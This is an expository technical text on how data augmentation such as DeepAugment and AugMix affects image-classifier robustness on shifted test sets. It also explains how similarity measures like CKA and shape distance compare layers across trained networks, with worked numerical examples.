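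DeepFashion Remixed is scored by mean average precision, which suits images with several labels; higher is better. DeepAugment raised the score from 77.6 to 79.7 on ordinary test images and from 55.1 to 56.3 on average over the eight shifted test sets, so the gap widened slightly, from 22.5 to 23.4 points. None of the methods improved scores on the shifted sets by more than one would expect from their scores on ordinary images.

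ImageNet-A is a set of unaltered photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 had misclassified them. The baseline's accuracy is 2.2%, DeepAugment's is 3.5%, and the combination's is 3.9%. A ResNet-152 without heavy augmentation reaches 6.1%, and Res2Net-50, which is about as deep as ResNet-50 but has a different block design, reaches 14.6%. Scores this close to zero are hard to interpret because choosing the images this way guarantees that an ordinary ResNet-50 will do badly.

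### Effective robustness

A network can get more shifted images right because it is a better classifier overall. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of one network whose accuracy falls from 80% to 75% under a shift and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second network is more accurate on the shifted images, but it loses 14 percentage points while the first loses 5.

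Comparing only the size of the drop can also mislead. The adversarially trained network, which was trained on images with small pixel changes chosen to mislead the classifier, had the smallest gap in error rate between photographs and renditions of any ResNet-50 that Hendrycks and colleagues tested. But it misclassified 25.1% of the photographs and 68.6% of the renditions, more than the baseline in both cases.

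Taori and colleagues therefore compare each network with what its ordinary accuracy would predict. They took up to 78 networks trained on ImageNet without any special method for robustness and plotted their accuracy on the shifted images against their accuracy on ordinary ones. They converted both accuracies to a logit scale, log(p/(1 − p)), on which the points lie close to a straight line, and fitted that line. If acc₁ is a network's accuracy on ordinary images, acc₂ its accuracy on shifted images, and β(acc₁) the value that the line predicts, its effective robustness is

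ρ = acc₂ − β(acc₁)

Suppose ordinary networks with 92% accuracy on photographs usually recognize 36% of renditions. If an augmented network with the same accuracy on photographs recognizes 46% of renditions, its effective robustness is 10 points.

A method could still raise ρ while lowering both accuracies, so Taori and colleagues also measure relative robustness, which is a network's accuracy on the shifted images with the method minus its accuracy without it. They consider a method useful only if both ρ and relative robustness are positive. On ImageNet-R, the combined ResNet-50 has a relative robustness of 10.7 points (63.9 − 53.2).

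### Do gains on synthetic corruptions carry over?

Taori and colleagues tested 204 networks in 213 conditions and concluded that robustness to synthetic changes rarely carries over to natural shifts (test sets of unmodified images). Among networks with some special training or extra data, effective robustness to corruptions correlated only weakly (r = 0.24) with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs collected in much the same way as ImageNet's. Hendrycks and colleagues concluded nearly the opposite because augmentation helped on ImageNet-R and Real Blurry Images, which also contain unmodified images.

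Taori and colleagues then added the DeepAugment networks to their own comparison:

- On ImageNet-C, the combination of DeepAugment and AugMix had an effective robustness of 14.2 points with ResNet-50 and 13.2 with ResNeXt-101, a larger residual network. A ResNet-50 trained directly on four of ImageNet-C's corruptions reached 13.3.
- On ImageNet-R, the same two networks had 10.2 and 11.2 points.
- On ImageNetV2, and on ObjectNet, which shows objects in a variety of scenes, DeepAugment provided no effective robustness.

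The two groups thus largely agree about what DeepAugment does but disagree about how far to generalize from it. The answer depends on which natural shifts are considered. Renditions and blurry photographs differ from ImageNet in texture and fine detail, which DeepAugment also changes. ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet consist of ordinary photographs that differ from ImageNet in ways DeepAugment does not imitate. Taori and colleagues' own figures for ImageNet-R support this reading. The correlation between robustness to corruptions and robustness to renditions was only 0.35 across all the networks with special training or extra data, but 0.76 among those with robustness methods other than adversarial training.

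In broader comparisons, too, the benefit depends on the shift. In *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021) trained more than 85,000 models with 19 methods on six datasets, including tissue images from different hospitals and wildlife photographs from different places. Augmentation and pretraining often helped, but no method was best in every case. They tested AugMix without its consistency loss and did not test DeepAugment.

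In *Control+Shift* (2024), Friedman and Chowers used an image generator to produce both training and test images, so that they could control how much the two sets differed. RandAugment, which applies random standard operations such as rotations and colour changes, made the networks more robust, but accuracy still fell by around 10% under a shift that people barely notice.

### Resemblance between augmentations and corruptions

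Even an augmentation that leaves out the test corruptions can produce images that look much like them. Mintun and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 using geometric operations, such as shifting the image, and overlaid several altered copies as AugMix does. None of the operations was a blur, but overlaid copies of a shifted image look blurred. These networks did much better on motion blur than the baseline, while networks trained on colour changes did not.

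To measure such resemblance, Mintun and colleagues used the last hidden layer of a network trained with only standard augmentation. Let f̂(x) be that layer's activations for image x. For a transformation t, which may be an augmentation or a corruption, they computed the average change that it causes over a fixed sample of images:

f(t) = average over x of [f̂(t(x)) − f̂(x)]

Two transformations are perceptually similar if they move the activations by similar amounts in similar directions. To compare an augmentation method with a corruption, they drew many random transformations from the method and took the distance from the corruption to the closest one. This is the minimal sample distance:

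d = min over sampled a of ‖f(a) − average of f(c)‖

Here a is an augmentation and c is a random instance of the corruption. Suppose there are two activations, the corruption moves the features by (4, 0) on average, and three sampled augmentations move them by (0, 3), (3, 1) and (−5, 2). The distances are 5.0, 1.4 and 9.2, so d is the smallest of these, 1.4. Using the average of the three augmentations, (−0.7, 2), would give a distance of about 5.1 and make the method look unrelated to the corruption.

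Mintun and colleagues used the closest sample because a network can learn from rare examples. When they trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, the error on impulse noise stayed low until the mixture contained almost none of it.

They then trained networks on CIFAR-10 with all 512 possible subsets of nine basic operations. A smaller distance was usually associated with a lower error, and the rank correlation was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions. Brightness was an exception. AugMix, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches of the image, mostly followed the same trend. This correlation cannot prove that resemblance causes the gain, but the motion blur experiment makes this plausible.

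The evidence on DeepAugment comes from a second benchmark, ImageNet-C̄ ("C-bar"). Mintun and colleagues wrote 30 new corruptions and selected the ten whose effects on the activations were least like those of ImageNet-C. They fixed the selection before looking at any results for augmented networks, and set the severities so that the baseline's average error would be about the same as on ImageNet-C. The last two columns give the improvement over the baseline in percentage points.

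| Training (ResNet-50) | Error on ImageNet-C (%) | Error on ImageNet-C̄ (%) | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on ImageNet-C̄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 58.1 | 57.7 | | |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| Stylized ImageNet | 52.4 | 55.8 | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| DeepAugment | 46.6 | 51.0 | 11.5 | 6.7 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 17.1 | 9.4 |

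On the new corruptions, DeepAugment keeps a little under 60% of its gain, a much larger share than Patch Gaussian keeps, and the combination remains the best of the methods. The new corruptions are not simply harder, since five networks that do not rely mainly on augmentation showed no consistent loss on them, and three did better.

The remaining gain, however, comes almost entirely from three corruptions. DeepAugment lowers the error from 68.6% to 41.7% on blue-noise samples, from 79.0% to 50.9% on noise with a single spatial frequency, and from 84.7% to 74.6% on concentric sine waves. On the other seven corruptions, which include coloured plasma patterns, a checkerboard of hidden squares, and sparkles, the average error is 49.3% for the baseline and 49.0% for DeepAugment. Adding AugMix lowers it to 47.2%. Mintun and colleagues also suspect that their measure understates how similar blue-noise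 samples are to impulse noise.

DeepAugment therefore helps a network resist some corruptions beyond those in ImageNet-C, but far from all of them. Resemblance between the augmentations and the ImageNet-C corruptions cannot fully explain such losses, since Stylized ImageNet also loses most of its gain even though its paintings look unlike any of the corruptions. Mintun and colleagues suggest that Stylized ImageNet may help mainly with fine-grained distortions, which are less common in the new set.

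They also suggest a way to reconcile Taori's results with Hendrycks's. Training on synthetic changes should help with a real shift if the two are perceptually similar, and probably won't help otherwise. They did not measure any real shifts, so this remains a hypothesis, but it is consistent with DeepAugment's success on blurry photographs and failure on ImageNetV2.

### Augmentation against a billion Instagram images

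Hendrycks and colleagues used ResNeXt-101 to compare augmenting a small training set with using a much larger one. They trained one version on ImageNet with DeepAugment and AugMix. They trained the other to predict the hashtags of about a billion Instagram images, roughly 1,000 times as many labelled images as ImageNet has, and then trained it on ImageNet.

| ResNeXt-101 | Clean error (%) | mCE | ImageNet-R error (%) | ImageNet-A accuracy (%) |
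|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 20.7 | 66.7 | 57.5 | 10.2 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 20.1 | 44.5 | 47.9 | 11.5 |
| Instagram pretraining | 17.8 | 51.7 | 24.2 | 45.4 |

Augmentation does better than pretraining on 13 of the 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C. Pretraining does better on fog and brightness, perhaps because people post many photographs taken in fog or unusual light. It also does much better on renditions and on ImageNet-A.

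The network pretrained on Instagram images had probably seen many paintings and cartoons before the test, because Instagram contains a great deal of art and nobody removed it from the pretraining set. Its result on renditions therefore may not show that it can cope with unfamiliar images. Extra data alone does not seem to be enough. Pretraining a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-21K, which is about ten times the size of ImageNet, lowered the error on renditions only from 63.9% to 62.8%. Taori and colleagues likewise found that several networks trained on 100 million web images or on ImageNet-21K had effective robustness on ImageNet-R that was close to zero or negative.

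A later experiment tests the explanation more directly with CLIP, a network that learns from web images and their captions. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) labelled thousands of images by hand as natural images or renditions, mainly according to whether fine texture survived. They then trained classifiers on these labels to sort entire datasets. Using strict settings, they estimated that renditions made up at least 7.9% (about 16 million images) of LAION-200M, a collection of about 200 million web images, and at least 0.4% (about 5,000 images) of ImageNet's training set.

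Mayilvahanan and colleagues then trained CLIP on 57 million web images that the classifier had judged to be natural. This model did markedly worse on renditions than CLIP trained on unfiltered web images. Much of CLIP's apparent robustness to renditions therefore comes from training on them. The same is probably true of the Instagram network, though the experiment did not include it.

### ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R as tests today

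Networks trained on web images may have already seen the kinds of image in either benchmark. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue this for ImageNet-C in *LAION-C*. They searched the web collection LAION-400M for the names of the corruptions and related terms, and easily found images with similar noise, blur, weather and compression damage. They also compared the collections using the Fréchet inception distance, which measures how far apart two sets of images are in a network's features. ImageNet-C was about 40 from LAION, while their own benchmark, LAION-C, was about 70.

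LAION-C uses six distortions that are rare even on the web. They rebuild the image as a mosaic of other pictures, shift its parts like a digital glitch, redraw it in short vertical lines, cover it with geometric shapes or patches of other images, or change its brightness in a checkerboard pattern. The classifier only has to choose among 16 broad classes, such as dog or boat. A ResNet-50 with a modern training recipe classifies 81.2% of ordinary ImageNet images correctly but only 19.9% of LAION-C images. The best network, a large vision transformer called EVA, reached 67.5% on LAION-C, and the best of 19 human participants reached 55.2%.

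Li and colleagues also take LAION-C's difficulty as a sign that it is further from the training data. This is weaker evidence than the distances, because a distortion can be difficult simply by hiding the object. They partly answer this objection by fine-tuning a large network on the distortions, which raised its accuracy on the vertical lines, for example, from 51.2% to 93.6%. Most of the images must therefore still contain enough information to classify them.

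The older benchmark, ImageNet-C, still has some use for ranking networks. Among 40 networks with at least 60% accuracy on ImageNet-C, the rank correlation between the two benchmarks (Kendall's τ) was 0.66, which means that about five in six pairs of networks come in the same order on both. But a web-trained network's high score on ImageNet-C may reflect familiarity with blur and noise as much as an ability to handle new distortions.

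The objection is much weaker for the DeepAugment networks, which were trained only on ImageNet and distorted copies of it. Comparing an augmented ResNet-50 with its baseline on these test sets therefore still tests them under distribution shift, except to the extent that DeepAugment's images resemble the corruptions. However, Mayilvahanan and colleagues classified at least 5% of ImageNet-R as natural images, so error rates on true renditions may be somewhat higher than the published ones.

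## How to compare the same layer in two trained networks

To find out which layers change under augmentation, researchers first run two networks, a baseline and one trained with augmentation, on the same n images. The activations at one layer form two matrices, X for the baseline and Y for the augmented network, each with one row per image. A similarity measure reduces the two matrices to a single number.

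### Why neurons do not pair up

The columns of X and Y do not correspond, so a researcher cannot compare the matrices by subtracting one from the other. Reordering the columns helps if every neuron in one network has a counterpart in the other, but some neurons may not have one. Suppose, ignoring ReLU, that one network has a neuron for vertical edges and another for horizontal edges, so that a vertical edge produces the activations (1, 0) and a horizontal edge produces (0, 1). A second network might produce (0.7, 0.7) and (0.7, −0.7) for the same edges. Both of its neurons respond to both kinds of edge, so no reordering can match them to the first network's neurons. The next layer can still use either version because it computes weighted sums, and the sum of the second network's two activations is nonzero only for the vertical edge, while their difference is nonzero only for the horizontal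 edge.

Real networks seem closer to the second case. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier attempt to find groups of neurons in two networks that could reproduce each other's activations through weighted sums. In the middle layers, the largest matching groups were very small.

Two networks' representations may need to be aligned before they are compared, even if both networks started from the same random weights. Tianxiao He, Williams and Harvey (2026), in *How Data Augmentation Shapes Neural Representations*, trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with the same seed and different amounts of noise in the training images. When they compared the activations directly, the distances between networks had no orderly relation to the amount of noise. An orderly relation appeared only after they rotated the representations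 to fit each other as closely as possible.

### Which differences a measure should ignore

A measure of similarity between two layers has to not depend on the order of the neurons. Most researchers also want it to be unaffected by changes in the average activation or overall scale, and by rotations or reflections of the activation space, since these preserve the relative distances between images. They disagree about whether it should be unaffected by stretching some directions more than others.

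The argument for ignoring stretching is that the next layer can undo it. In the linear networks that Braun and colleagues analyzed, the next layer can undo any change made by an invertible matrix. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), an older family of measures, ignores all such changes.

Kornblith and colleagues give two arguments against ignoring stretching. The mathematical one is that a measure that ignores all stretching gives the same score to any two representations if the layer has at least as many neurons as there are images and no image's activations are a weighted sum of the others'. Stage 1 of ResNet-50 has far more values per image than ImageNet has validation images, so such a measure could not distinguish a trained stage 1 from a random one unless the researcher first averaged or discarded most of the values.

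The other argument is that scale matters in training, because gradient descent learns fastest along the directions in which its inputs vary most. Kornblith and colleagues also found that networks trained from different random weights had similar directions of greatest variation, which suggests that training regularly produces similar relative amounts of variation across directions. They therefore recommend measures that ignore rotation and uniform scaling but not stretching some directions more than others.

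This is a compromise, because ReLU acts on each neuron separately. Multiplying one neuron's activations by three and dividing its outgoing weights by three affects these measures, even though a ReLU network's output stays exactly the same. Rotating the activations before ReLU has no effect on the measures, although it usually changes the output.

### Centered kernel alignment

CKA compares how each network arranges the images relative to one another. For a matrix M, let ‖M‖ be the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Linear CKA is

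CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

and takes four steps to compute:

1. Subtract each column's mean from that column, in both X and Y.
2. Multiply the transpose of Y by X, square every entry of the result and add up the squares.
3. Compute ‖XᵀX‖ and ‖YᵀY‖ in the same way, but take the square root of each sum.
4. Divide the number from step 2 by the product of the two numbers from step 3.

The score is 1 if the two arrangements of images are the same apart from rotation, reflection and overall scale, and 0 if no column of X is correlated with any column of Y.

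CKA can also be computed by comparing images instead of neurons. XXᵀ is an n by n table of the dot products between every pair of images' activations in the first network, and YYᵀ is the same table for the second. CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two tables when each is written out as one long vector. Both tables have one row and one column per image, so the two networks' neurons do not need to match.

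Kornblith and colleagues tested CKA on ten ten-layer networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different random initial weights. For each layer of one network, they looked for the most similar layer in another. With CKA, this was the layer at the same depth 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for linear regression and at most 15.1% for the variants of CCA. This is good evidence that CKA can be used to identify the same layer in two networks, but weaker evidence that it can detect the effect of augmentation, because layers at different depths probably differ much more than the same layer does between a baseline network and one trained with augmentation.

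### Shape distance

Shape distance measures the angle that remains between two representations after the best possible alignment. He and colleagues compute it as follows:

1. Subtract the column means, as for CKA.
2. Divide X by ‖X‖ and Y by ‖Y‖, which gives two matrices, Z_X and Z_Y, of size 1.
3. Find the singular values of Z_YᵀZ_X, which are the factors by which this matrix stretches space along its main directions, and add them up.
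4. Take the arccosine of the sum.

As a formula, with σ₁, σ₂ and so on for the singular values, the distance is

ρ(X, Y) = arccos(σ₁ + σ₂ + …)

The sum in step 3 is the largest overlap between the two sets of points that any rotation or reflection can produce. The distance is in radians and ranges from 0 for a perfect match to at most π/2, or about 1.57. It obeys the triangle inequality, so two augmented networks that are each within 0.2 of the baseline are within 0.4 of each other. Like CKA, the distance depends only on the dot products between images.

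### An example with four images

Suppose that a layer has two neurons and that four images produce these activations:

| Image | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (3, 0) |
| 2 | (−1, 0) | (−3, 0) |
| 3 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| 4 | (0, −1) | (0, −1) |

Y is X with the first axis stretched by a factor of 3, and the columns of both already have means of zero. YᵀX is diagonal with entries 6 and 2, so the numerator of CKA is 6² + 2² = 40. XᵀX is diagonal with entries 2 and 2, and YᵀY is diagonal with entries 18 and 2. Their Frobenius norms are √8 ≈ 2.83 and √328 ≈ 18.11. The denominator is the product of these norms, about 51.2, so CKA is about 0.78.

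For the shape distance, ‖X‖ is 2 and ‖Y‖ is √20, or about 4.47. Dividing YᵀX by their product, 8.94, gives a matrix with singular values 0.671 and 0.224. The distance is the arccosine of their sum, 0.894, which is about 0.46 radians, or 27 degrees.

The two representations differ clearly on both measures, but they contain the same linearly decodable information. Any weighted sum of the columns of X equals a weighted sum of the columns of Y with the first weight divided by 3, so a linear classifier can separate the images in the same ways using either representation. A lower score therefore does not necessarily mean that the second network has lost information.

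A real loss can produce almost the same score. The table applies other changes to the same X.

| Change to X | CKA | Shape distance | Linear information lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation or uniform scaling | 1 | 0 | None |
| First axis stretched by 3 | 0.78 | 0.46 | None |
| First axis stretched by 10 | 0.71 | 0.69 | None |
| First axis set to zero | 0.71 | 0.79 | Images 1 and 2 become identical |

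Stretching an axis by a factor of 10 and deleting it have nearly the same effect on CKA. Shape distance separates the two cases slightly better, but a researcher could not determine which had happened from either score alone. The researcher could find out by training a linear probe, a classifier that takes the layer's activations as input, because the probe would fail to distinguish images 1 and 2 only after the deletion.

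CKA also gives more weight than shape distance to the directions with the most variation, because it squares each direction's contribution. In the first example, the stretched axis supplies 90% of the numerator of CKA (36 of 40) but only 75% of the sum for shape distance.

### The seed baseline

Two networks that differ only in their random starting weights already have different representations. A CKA of 0.8 between a baseline and an augmented network is therefore evidence of an augmentation effect only if two baselines with different starting weights have a higher CKA with each other.

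He and colleagues make the comparison with four networks: a baseline and an augmented network from seed 1, with representations X₁ and Y₁, and the same pair from seed 2, with X₂ and Y₂. They average the distances in two ways:

D_aug = ½ [ρ(X₁, Y₁) + ρ(X₂, Y₂)]

D_seed = ½ [ρ(X₁, X₂) + ρ(Y₁, Y₂)]

D_aug is the average distance between networks that share a seed but differ in augmentation, and D_seed is the average distance between networks that share an augmentation but differ in seed. For example, if the two same-seed pairs are 0.60 and 0.64 apart and the two same-augmentation pairs are 0.50 and 0.46 apart, D_aug is 0.62 and D_seed is 0.48, so changing the augmentation changed the layer more than changing the seed did.

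He and colleagues applied this to a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, using Patch Gaussian as the augmentation, the layer just before the classifier, and three seeds. With weak noise, D_aug and D_seed were about equal, even though the networks compared in D_aug started from the same weights. Small changes early in training can apparently lead a network to a different solution, much as a new seed does. D_aug rose above D_seed only when the noise strength reached about 0.2. Three seeds provide only three pairs, so the exact threshold is uncertain, but the experiment shows that a measurable change in a layer is sometimes no larger than ordinary variation between training runs.

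The baseline is the difference between networks that vary only in their random seed. It has to be measured at the same layer as the augmentation effect, because it can vary with depth. For DeepAugment, this would require several networks trained with the augmentation and several without. A researcher with only one DeepAugment network can measure how much networks trained without DeepAugment differ from each other, but not how much DeepAugment networks do. Comparing two networks trained without DeepAugment for the same length would also miss any effect of its larger training set.

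### Clean images or shifted images

The choice of images matters as much as the choice of measure. He and colleagues point out that augmentation is usually expected to make a network represent altered versions of an image more similarly. Whether it does so doesn't directly affect how the network arranges clean images. They used only clean test images, so they measured a lasting change in how the networks represent ordinary photographs.

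Suppose an augmented network has learned to remove noise in its first layers and is otherwise identical to the baseline. On clean images there is no noise to remove, so CKA is 1 at every later layer. On noisy images CKA drops, because only the augmented network removes the noise. Comparing the networks only on clean images would therefore miss what makes the augmented one robust. Conversely, two networks can differ on clean images in ways that don't affect how they process noisy ones.

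Researchers can therefore make three different comparisons:

- Running both networks on clean images tests whether augmentation has changed the way they represent ordinary photographs.
- Running both on corrupted images or renditions tests whether they differ on the images for which augmentation improves accuracy.
- Running one network on clean images and their corrupted copies tests how far the corruption moves its activations. Repeating this with the other network shows which of the two is more invariant.

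The first two methods work with any set of images, including ImageNet-R, because both networks can process the same image. The third method needs matched pairs of images, which ImageNet-C has and ImageNet-R does not.

Shifted images can also make two networks look more alike than they are. If a test set mixes fog with noise, the difference between foggy and noisy images may be the largest source of variation in both networks' activations. CKA could then be high because both networks separate fog from noise, even if they represent the objects differently. Computing a separate score for each corruption avoids this.

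### How many images, and which activations

The number of images affects the similarity score. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that linear CKA was stable on ImageNet with 10,000 images, ten from each class. A version of CKA that depends mostly on close neighbours needed 30,000 to be stable.

Memory is a bigger problem in the early layers. The full activations of ResNet-50's stage 1 for 10,000 images would take about 32 gigabytes at four bytes per value. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020), in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, estimate CKA from small batches of images so that they don't have to hold all the activations in memory at once. They also exclude each image's similarity to itself by setting the diagonals of the image-by-image tables to zero.

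He and colleagues instead reduced each large layer to its 1,000 directions of greatest variation before computing the shape distance. These directions kept at least 75% of the variance. If augmentation mainly affected the discarded directions, this step would hide some of the change.

Kornblith and colleagues found that in a 62-layer residual network, the outputs of different blocks resembled each other, while activations from inside the blocks did not. A comparison should therefore take activations from the same point in the block in both networks, usually just after the addition at the end.

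### High scores for damaged layers

CKA can fall when nothing useful has changed, as in the four-image example or when someone rescales a ReLU neuron's output and adjusts its outgoing weights to compensate. But the similarity between networks trained from different seeds suggests that ordinary training does not stretch directions at random. A low CKA between two trained networks therefore probably reflects a difference in training, though it takes a separate test to show whether that difference affects their predictions.

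A similarity measure can also fail in the opposite way, by giving a high score to a badly damaged layer. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) deleted directions of variation from the last layer of BERT, a language model, one at a time, starting with the smallest. After each deletion, they compared the damaged layer with the original, and counted the damage as detectable once the difference exceeded that between two networks with different random seeds. They also trained a linear probe to tell positive from negative film reviews, a task where guessing gives 50% accuracy, to measure how much useful information was lost.

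| Measure | Directions deleted before the damage was detectable | Probe accuracy at that point (80% originally) |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 97% | 63% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| Projection-weighted CCA | about 55% | 75% |

For matrices with Frobenius norm 1, the squared Procrustes distance equals 2 − 2cos(ρ), where ρ is the shape distance. The two distances therefore rank pairs of networks in the same order, and the result for one applies to the other. CKA did worst because the few directions with the most variance dominate it.

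Projection-weighted CCA detected the damage earliest but was very sensitive to the random seed. In another test on BERT, it measured a larger distance between the seventh layers of two networks with different seeds than between the seventh layer and any other layer of the same network. Seed differences are so large on this measure that they would hide most augmentation effects. Both tests used a language model, so the exact percentages may not hold for image classifiers.

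CKA's dependence on high-variance directions probably matters for classifiers too. Kornblith and colleagues compared the layer before the classifier in two CIFAR-10 networks and found that the networks shared only about ten directions, roughly one for each class. In late layers, CKA may mostly measure whether two networks separate the classes in the same way. A feature that helps a network classify blurred images but accounts for little of the variance would barely affect the CKA score.

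### Distance and robustness

A layer can differ greatly from the same layer in the baseline without its network being more robust. Ding and colleagues trained 100 ResNet-14 networks on CIFAR-10 with different seeds and the same augmentation. For each of 19 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, the CIFAR-10 counterpart of ImageNet-C, they used the most accurate network as a reference. They checked whether networks whose layers differed more from the reference's on clean images also differed more from it in accuracy on the corrupted images.

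A network's distance from the reference network was barely correlated with the difference in their accuracy. Averaged over corruptions and layers, the rank correlation (Spearman's ρ, which is 1 for a perfect match in order) was 0.060 for Procrustes distance and 0.057 for CKA. The Procrustes correlation was 0.171 for shot noise and −0.225 for contrast, where more distant networks tended to be closer to the reference in accuracy.

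This may be partly because the networks did not differ enough. In a similar test with 100 fine-tuned BERT models, accuracy on an unusual set of sentences ranged from 0 to nearly 60%, and the correlations were much higher, at 0.551 for Procrustes distance and 0.462 for CKA. Heavy augmentation usually changes accuracy on corrupted images more than a new seed does, so distances might predict its effects better. But a network that is more robust than the baseline and one that is less robust can be equally far from it, so distance alone doesn't show whether augmentation improved robustness.

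### The augmentation test in ReSi

*ReSi* includes a more direct test of whether a measure can detect augmentation. It trains image networks with Gaussian noise at a low, medium or high maximum strength, using five different seeds at each level, then runs them all on the same clean test images. A good measure should find two networks with the same noise level more similar than two with different levels. Networks at the same level differ only in their seeds, so their similarity provides the seed baseline.

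The score is the area under the precision-recall curve. It is 1 if every pair from the same group ranks above every pair from different groups. With three groups of five networks, 30 of the 105 pairs are from the same group, so random ranking would score about 0.29. The table gives the results for residual networks on CIFAR-100 and on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The last column is the average of the other six.

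| Measure | ImageNet-100: ResNet-18 | ResNet-34 | ResNet-101 | CIFAR-100: ResNet-18 | ResNet-34 | ResNet-101 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned cosine similarity | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Jaccard similarity | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| CKA | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Shape distance | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.98 | 0.62 |
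| Singular-vector CCA | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Permutation Procrustes | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.50 |

CKA and shape distance separate the groups almost perfectly for ResNet-101 on CIFAR-100 but poorly for ResNet-18 on the same dataset. A study that used only one of them could miss a real effect of augmentation on some networks. Permutation Procrustes, which matches neurons one to one, separates the groups poorly in every case, as expected if neurons in one network have no exact counterparts in the other.

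Jaccard similarity is steadier than CKA. For each image, it takes the ten nearest neighbours in each network and divides the number of shared neighbours by the number that appear in either list. If six of the ten are shared, the lists contain 14 different images and the similarity is 6/14, or 0.43. Of the 24 measures *ReSi* compared in six tests on image networks, Jaccard similarity ranked first overall and CKA ranked eighth.

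Aligned cosine similarity rotates one representation to fit the other, much as shape distance does, and then averages the cosine between the two representations of each image. Its better results may come from weighting every image equally, whereas shape distance gives more weight to images with large activations.

The ranking of measures comes from a single augmentation and the last hidden layer. The vision test also has no group trained without noise, so it tests how well each score separates levels of augmentation rather than augmented networks from a baseline. DeepAugment changes colours and textures as well as adding noise-like patterns, and a different measure could work better for comparing its effects on earlier stages.

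## Which layers change when augmentation changes

In 2023, researchers compared ten residual networks, each trained with a different augmentation, with two networks trained without any. They computed CKA one layer at a time and used the similarity of the two unaugmented networks, which differed only in their random seed, as the reference. The impact of an augmentation on a layer is the percentage by which CKA falls below that reference:

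impact = 100 × (C_seed − C_aug) / C_seed

C_seed is the CKA between the two unaugmented networks at that layer, and C_aug is the CKA between an augmented network and an unaugmented one. If C_seed is 0.90 and C_aug is 0.72, the impact is 20%. An impact of zero means the augmentation changed the layer no more than a new seed did.

Mixup and CutMix had the largest impact. Mixup blends two training images and their labels, so a picture might be labeled 70% dog and 30% boat. CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into another and divides the label according to area. Both methods change the labels as well as the images, so the comparison cannot separate the two effects. AugMix blends altered versions of a single image and leaves the label unchanged, so we can infer little about it from the mixup result.

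Which layers changed with the augmentation depended on whether the network was pretrained. Changing the augmentation mainly affected the deep layers of networks fine-tuned from pretrained weights, but it affected both early and deep layers of networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10.

### One pair of reference networks

Two unaugmented networks provide only one value of C_seed per layer, which is not enough to estimate how much it varies between pairs. Suppose that at some layer the CKA between unaugmented networks ranges from 0.75 to 0.85, depending on the pair, and that an augmented network scores 0.78. The impact is then 8% if the most similar pair is the reference and −4% if the least similar pair is.

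Testing ten augmentations doesn't solve this problem, because all ten are compared against the same reference pair of unaugmented networks. If those two networks happen to be unusually alike at one layer, every augmentation will appear to have a large effect there. Ten curves that peak at the same depth could therefore all result from a chance similarity in that one pair.

The formula itself can also affect which layers show the most impact, because the same fall in CKA gives a higher percentage in layers that already vary more between seeds. A fall of 0.05 is an impact of about 5% where C_seed is 0.95 and 10% where it is 0.50.

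The ranking of augmentations within a layer is more reliable, because C_seed is the same for all ten and the order depends only on C_aug. Each augmentation still has only one training run, so another seed could easily change small differences in rank. The large effect of mixup and CutMix is probably real, but the finding that networks trained from scratch change at both ends is much less certain. *ReSi* used five networks for each level of augmentation, which gives ten same-level pairs instead of one, but it compared only the last hidden layer.

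Seed differences are a particular concern in the early layers. *Vision CNNs trained to estimate spatial latents learned similar ventral-stream-aligned representations* (2024) compared ResNet-18 networks trained on different tasks, such as estimating an object's position. In the early and middle layers, most networks trained to estimate different spatial properties were almost as similar as networks trained on the same task with different seeds. Augmentation changes the images rather than the task, so it may affect early layers more than a change of task does. But if changing the task alters early layers only slightly more than changing the seed, several seeds are needed to show that augmentation has an effect there.

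### Fine-tuning and training from scratch

The result for fine-tuned networks is easier to trust. Networks fine-tuned from the same trained weights start with identical early layers, which already respond to edges and colours that are useful for most images. Fine-tuning is usually short and should change these layers little, so their CKA should be close to 1 with or without augmentation, whichever pair of networks serves as the reference. Networks trained from scratch have to learn their early layers from the augmented images.

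A layer's activations depend on every layer before it, so they can change even when the layer's own weights do not. In *Paradox in Deep Neural Networks*, Akbarinia and Gegenfurtner (2019) compared the weights directly. They trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, then fine-tuned copies of it for five or ten epochs on images with altered contrast, lighting or gamma, with blur, or with one of four kinds of noise. Some copies were fine-tuned on one type of change and others on all eight. To compare two networks, they matched the filters in each layer one to one and calculated the correlation between the weights of each matched pair.

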